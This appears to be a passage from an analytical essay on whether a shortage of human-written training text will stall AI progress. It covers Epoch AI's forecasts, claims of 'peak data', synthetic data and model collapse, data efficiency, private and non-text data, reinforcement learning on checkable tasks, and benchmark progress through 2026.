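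The totals in the table stopped rising after spring 2025. The largest dataset had 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024, and at Epoch's 2024 growth rate of 2.4 times a year, it should have reached about 58 trillion by mid-2026. Epoch has since put growth at 3.7 times a year, but none of the 2026 reports in the table gives a total above Qwen3's 36 trillion. If growth resumed from 36 trillion tokens at the end of 2026, at 2.4 times a year, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion in 2029, a year after Epoch's median estimate.

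The apparent pause may partly reflect what developers choose to publish. When Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, it said it had used "considerably more data" than for the previous model, with stricter filtering, according to The Decoder. The article gives no number, but if the comparison is with Qwen3, the new total is above 36 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is unclear how much of that was new text.

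### Undisclosed datasets

The leading US labs no longer publish dataset sizes for their main models, which makes the forecast harder to judge. When text runs out depends on the largest dataset anyone uses, and the developers most likely to have it disclose the least. OpenAI described GPT-3's training data in 2020, but Our World in Data notes that the sizes given for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra, are speculative. The published totals come mostly from companies whose models trail the leading ones. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, puts DeepSeek's best model roughly three to six months behind the leading closed models.

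Outside estimates of the size of GPT-4's training dataset differ. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues reasoned from the model's estimated compute that a compute-optimal dataset would have had about 13 trillion tokens. If GPT-4's dataset was that large, OpenAI had passed the 2022 estimate of high-quality text by March 2023, a year before DBRX and before either of the forecast's 90% intervals began. But Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion tokens, which would put it well below the 2022 estimate. The database also lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. A dataset of 150 trillion tokens would be half the effective stock, but the table includes no explanation of the figure, which is not a disclosure by OpenAI.

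## The argument that a shortage of data will stall AI

The data wall is the supposed point at which a lack of new training data halts or sharply slows AI progress. The full argument for it has five steps:

1. People have written only a finite amount of usable text.
2. Training datasets grow faster than that text does.
3. Datasets must therefore stop growing, or slow to the pace at which people write.
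4. Nothing can replace new human text.
5. AI progress therefore stalls.

Epoch's forecast supports the first three steps if datasets keep growing at their past rate and developers keep relying on public text. Other people added the last two. The 2022 paper put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues named synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and more efficient learning as the most likely ways forward. They reasoned that companies would spend far more on these methods once text became scarce, and wrote, "we expect such efforts to succeed".

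Epoch's researchers doubted that training on public human text could sustain growth for another decade. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, told the Associated Press that "there is a serious bottleneck here". That remark is easy to quote without mentioning that the researchers expected developers to get past the bottleneck.

### The case for a data wall

The best-known version comes from a talk that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He said that pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would "unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". Dastin (2024) reported the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. The line that spread furthest, "We've achieved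 peak data and there'll be no more", appears in a news story reposted by Low (2024). On one slide, Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI.

The contrast between chips and text is sound, because companies can build more chips but cannot build a second internet. The comparison with fuel is weaker, because training on a book doesn't use it up. If "peak data" means that datasets had reached their greatest size, it was wrong, because the largest published total for text, 18 trillion tokens at the time, doubled within five months.

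Sutskever did not predict a stall. He said existing data could take AI further, suggested that models could generate new data or compare several answers before replying, and expected superintelligent machines eventually. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026, give or take a few years.

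Elon Musk went further in January 2025. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), and this had happened "basically last year". He gave no figures, and later datasets are hard to reconcile with his claim. Microsoft, for example, pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion non-synthetic tokens, well above any total that developers had published by the end of 2024. Musk expected training to continue on synthetic data, although he warned that this would make models more likely to state falsehoods.

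Another reason to expect a shortage is that publishers can restrict AI companies' access to existing text. In December 2024 Nature reported an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that examines AI datasets. They checked which source sites in three widely used collections of cleaned web text had instructions for AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away. In the best and most heavily used parts of the collections, the restricted share of tokens rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Longpre strongly suspected that the shortage was already having an effect.

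The rise was steep, but a one-off loss of this size would barely change Epoch's date. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, losing a third of the entire effective stock would bring exhaustion forward by less than six months. Losing about 90% would bring it forward by two and a half years. Restrictions also don't affect copies that companies already hold, and publishers can lift the restrictions for a fee. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. Longpre expected academics, who cannot afford such deals, to suffer most.

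Will Depue makes the most developed recent case in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026). He calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" that developers have nearly used up, and argues for collecting data on the scale at which companies now build data centres. He is mainly concerned with knowledge that nobody has put online, such as undocumented procedures and skills that exist only in people's heads. Even a model that learned perfectly from every page on the web would lack this knowledge. He thinks today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those tasks.

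This wall is more plausible than one that stops all progress at once, because it allows for fast improvement in some fields and slow improvement in others. Depue believes that current methods can automate most knowledge work given enough data, and that data collection will determine how quickly this happens, so Depue is not predicting a stall.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which convenes an expert panel every five years, reached a similar view in November 2026. It concluded that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models cost too much. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase.

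These sources rely on Epoch to different degrees. Nature cites its 2024 forecast and builds a chart on it. Dastin's account of Sutskever's talk does not mention it. In the Musk story, the reference to Epoch came from Fortune, which misreported the range as 2028 to 2032. Depue uses the figure of 300 trillion tokens without naming its source. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts researchers' claims of "peak data" next to Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032, though those claims mean that the stock has already run out, while Epoch's range means that it may last until 2032.

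Sutskever, Musk and the Stanford panel expect developers to change methods and continue, while Depue thinks current methods will work if developers collect enough data. The claim that progress will stop is more common in news coverage, such as the 2023 story that described a shortage "stalling AI progress".

### Synthetic data and model collapse

If models could write their own training text, the supply would have no obvious limit. OpenAI said in 2024 that its systems generated about 100 billion words a day. That is more than 36 trillion a year, which Nature compared to the size of training datasets at the time.

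The usual objection to synthetic data is that models get worse when they are trained on their own output, an effect known as model collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), whose work Nature describes, called it Model Autophagy Disorder. In one example, a face-generating model trained partly on synthetic images began to produce faces with strange hash marks.

If one sentence in a thousand uses some rare construction, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the construction. A second model trained only on those sentences would have no examples of it, and neither would later models trained the same way. Over many generations, rare material is lost and errors accumulate. If the developer keeps the original sentences and adds the generated ones, the construction stays in the dataset.

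The standard reply to the objection is that developers can keep real data in the training set, an approach Villalobos and colleagues discussed in 2024. The 2024 AI Index report cited research in which performance collapsed after synthetic data replaced real data. The 2025 report cited newer findings that keeping real data could prevent collapse, but that adding synthetic data did not necessarily improve models. The proportions also matter, as the face model shows, because some of its training images were real.

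The experiments that replace real text with synthetic text are less relevant to the data wall argument, because a company that runs out of new human text still has its old text. It needs to know whether adding synthetic text to that collection improves the model.

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI finds "no definitive evidence" that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but the resulting models are no better than models trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task, but the SynthLLM family, which was trained this way, still trails the leading models on major tests.

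The result for mixtures is the best evidence that a shortage of data will stall AI, since it suggests that synthetic text helps a model reach a given level of performance sooner but doesn't raise the highest level it can reach. Synthetic text can still be useful without fully replacing human text. Developers already rely on it heavily, and it makes up almost half of Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI is also much more positive about synthetic data in post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model for particular uses. It reports that synthetic data in this phase improves reasoning and the handling of long documents, among other things.

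AI-generated text causes a separate problem when developers collect it by accident. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Filters can remove some of it, and older copies of the web contain little of it, but new crawls will yield less human writing than their size suggests.

### Getting more from the same text

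Developers can also try to learn more from the text they have. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3, but they did not know how much of this came from better use of data.

If the saving is split evenly between parameters and text, in line with compute-optimal training, each year's better algorithms would make the same text equivalent to about 1.6 times as much. Datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so better algorithms would make up for roughly half of the lost growth, measured in doublings. At the top of the interval they would make up for all of it, and at the bottom for only about an eighth. How severely a text shortage slows AI therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody has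 measured well.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose training text more carefully. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues did not find data selection very promising. They cited one experiment in which it helped about as much as enlarging the dataset by 20%, and another in which it helped less than tripling the dataset would have. Two years later Stanford HAI wrote that improving existing datasets increasingly drives performance gains, and that training on the most informative examples often beats training on everything.

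Its main example is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers removed duplicates on a large scale, selected text by quality and changed the data mixture at different stages of training. Stanford HAI says that a version with 32 billion parameters performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion, on several tests, including the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition for American high-school students. "Comparably" is generous, because the chart for that competition gives Olmo 3 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, which means Olmo 3 made three times as many mistakes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, since later training on mathematics problems can raise such a score whatever the quality of the original text. Still, it shows that a model can get fairly close to the leaders with far fewer tokens.

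A simpler option is to keep the text fixed and make the model larger. In the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, this shrinks the model-size term, A/N^α, but not the data term, B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues used a toy model of this kind, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, and found that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levelled off.

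If α and β are both rounded to one-third, compute-optimal training makes the second and third terms equal. An infinitely large model would remove the second term and so halve the part of the loss that training can reduce. To halve it by increasing parameters and text together, a developer would need eight times as much of each, and so 64 times the compute. The table shows what smaller increases in model size would achieve under the same assumptions.

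| Increase in parameters, same text | Increase in compute | Equivalent increase in compute-optimal training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 times | 5.6 times |
| 64 times | 64 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 36 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 64 times |

After text runs out, developers can sustain progress for some years, at a rising cost, by making models larger. The first increases in size waste little of the extra compute, but multiplying a model's size by 1,000 wastes most of it. Larger models also cost more to run.

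### Private, purchased and non-text data

Much human writing never appears in a search engine. To estimate how much, Villalobos and colleagues calculated the amount of text on a few large platforms and divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook, with about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, implied a total of 3,000 trillion for all the web text that search engines cannot reach. Instagram implied 580 trillion, Twitter 1,370 trillion and Reddit, which they included as a check, 140 trillion. Their average was 760 trillion, and messaging apps added about 1,000 trillion more.

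They calculated that even if one company could use all of it, the extra text would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. In practice, rival companies hold the data, much of it is low quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy. Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much data "only buys you around three years of scaling".

The same arithmetic applies to text that companies buy for volume, but most companies don't buy it for that reason. Depue puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030, much of it on work by experts in fields that the web covers badly. A few thousand worked examples from accountants would add very few tokens, but they might improve a model's accounting more than another trillion tokens of web pages would.

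The value of images and video as training data is harder to estimate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens, or the equivalent of 500 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would take in about 2 billion tokens by age four, less than 1/200,000 of LeCun's figure. LeCun was counting raw data, whereas Epoch was trying to count useful information. Nobody yet knows how much images and video can make up for missing text.

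### Tasks with checkable answers

Since 2024, developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that successful approaches become more likely. When a program can check the result, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its final number with the correct answer, the model can practise on the same problem many times without new human writing. The model trains on its own attempts, and the check filters out the bad ones. This avoids the main cause of model collapse, which is errors passing unchecked from one round of training to the next.

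Nature reported that OpenAI had emphasised this approach with o1, a model that also spends longer on each answer. Google DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaGeometry, learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples, without human demonstrations.

However, the method needs problems hard enough to teach the model something. Depue warns that developers are also "quickly running dry of hard tasks" and already pay experts to write many of the new ones. The method also works best in fields with firm rules, such as mathematics, programming and chess. No program can reliably score a legal strategy or a piece of historical writing. A shortage of text could therefore hold back some abilities long after others have stopped depending on it.

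### Progress through 2026

If AI had stalled, that should be visible in what models can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reported that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

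The score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. It should have levelled off if progress had depended on new human text and that text had run out in 2024, as Musk said. The rise also counts against the popular version of the argument, in which AI hits a ceiling in 2026. It does not rule out a later slowdown, and Epoch's median estimate for when public text will be used up is 2028.

AI's recent progress does not show that text is plentiful. The largest published total for training text has not grown since spring 2025, so the gains may owe little to additional text. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Depue credits much of the past year's progress to carefully collected data and custom reinforcement-learning tasks. The leading companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much each factor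 contributed. But if models improved this much without much more text, the data wall argument is weaker than if developers had found more of it, because running out would matter less.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This was a single round of testing, so it cannot show whether improvement has slowed.
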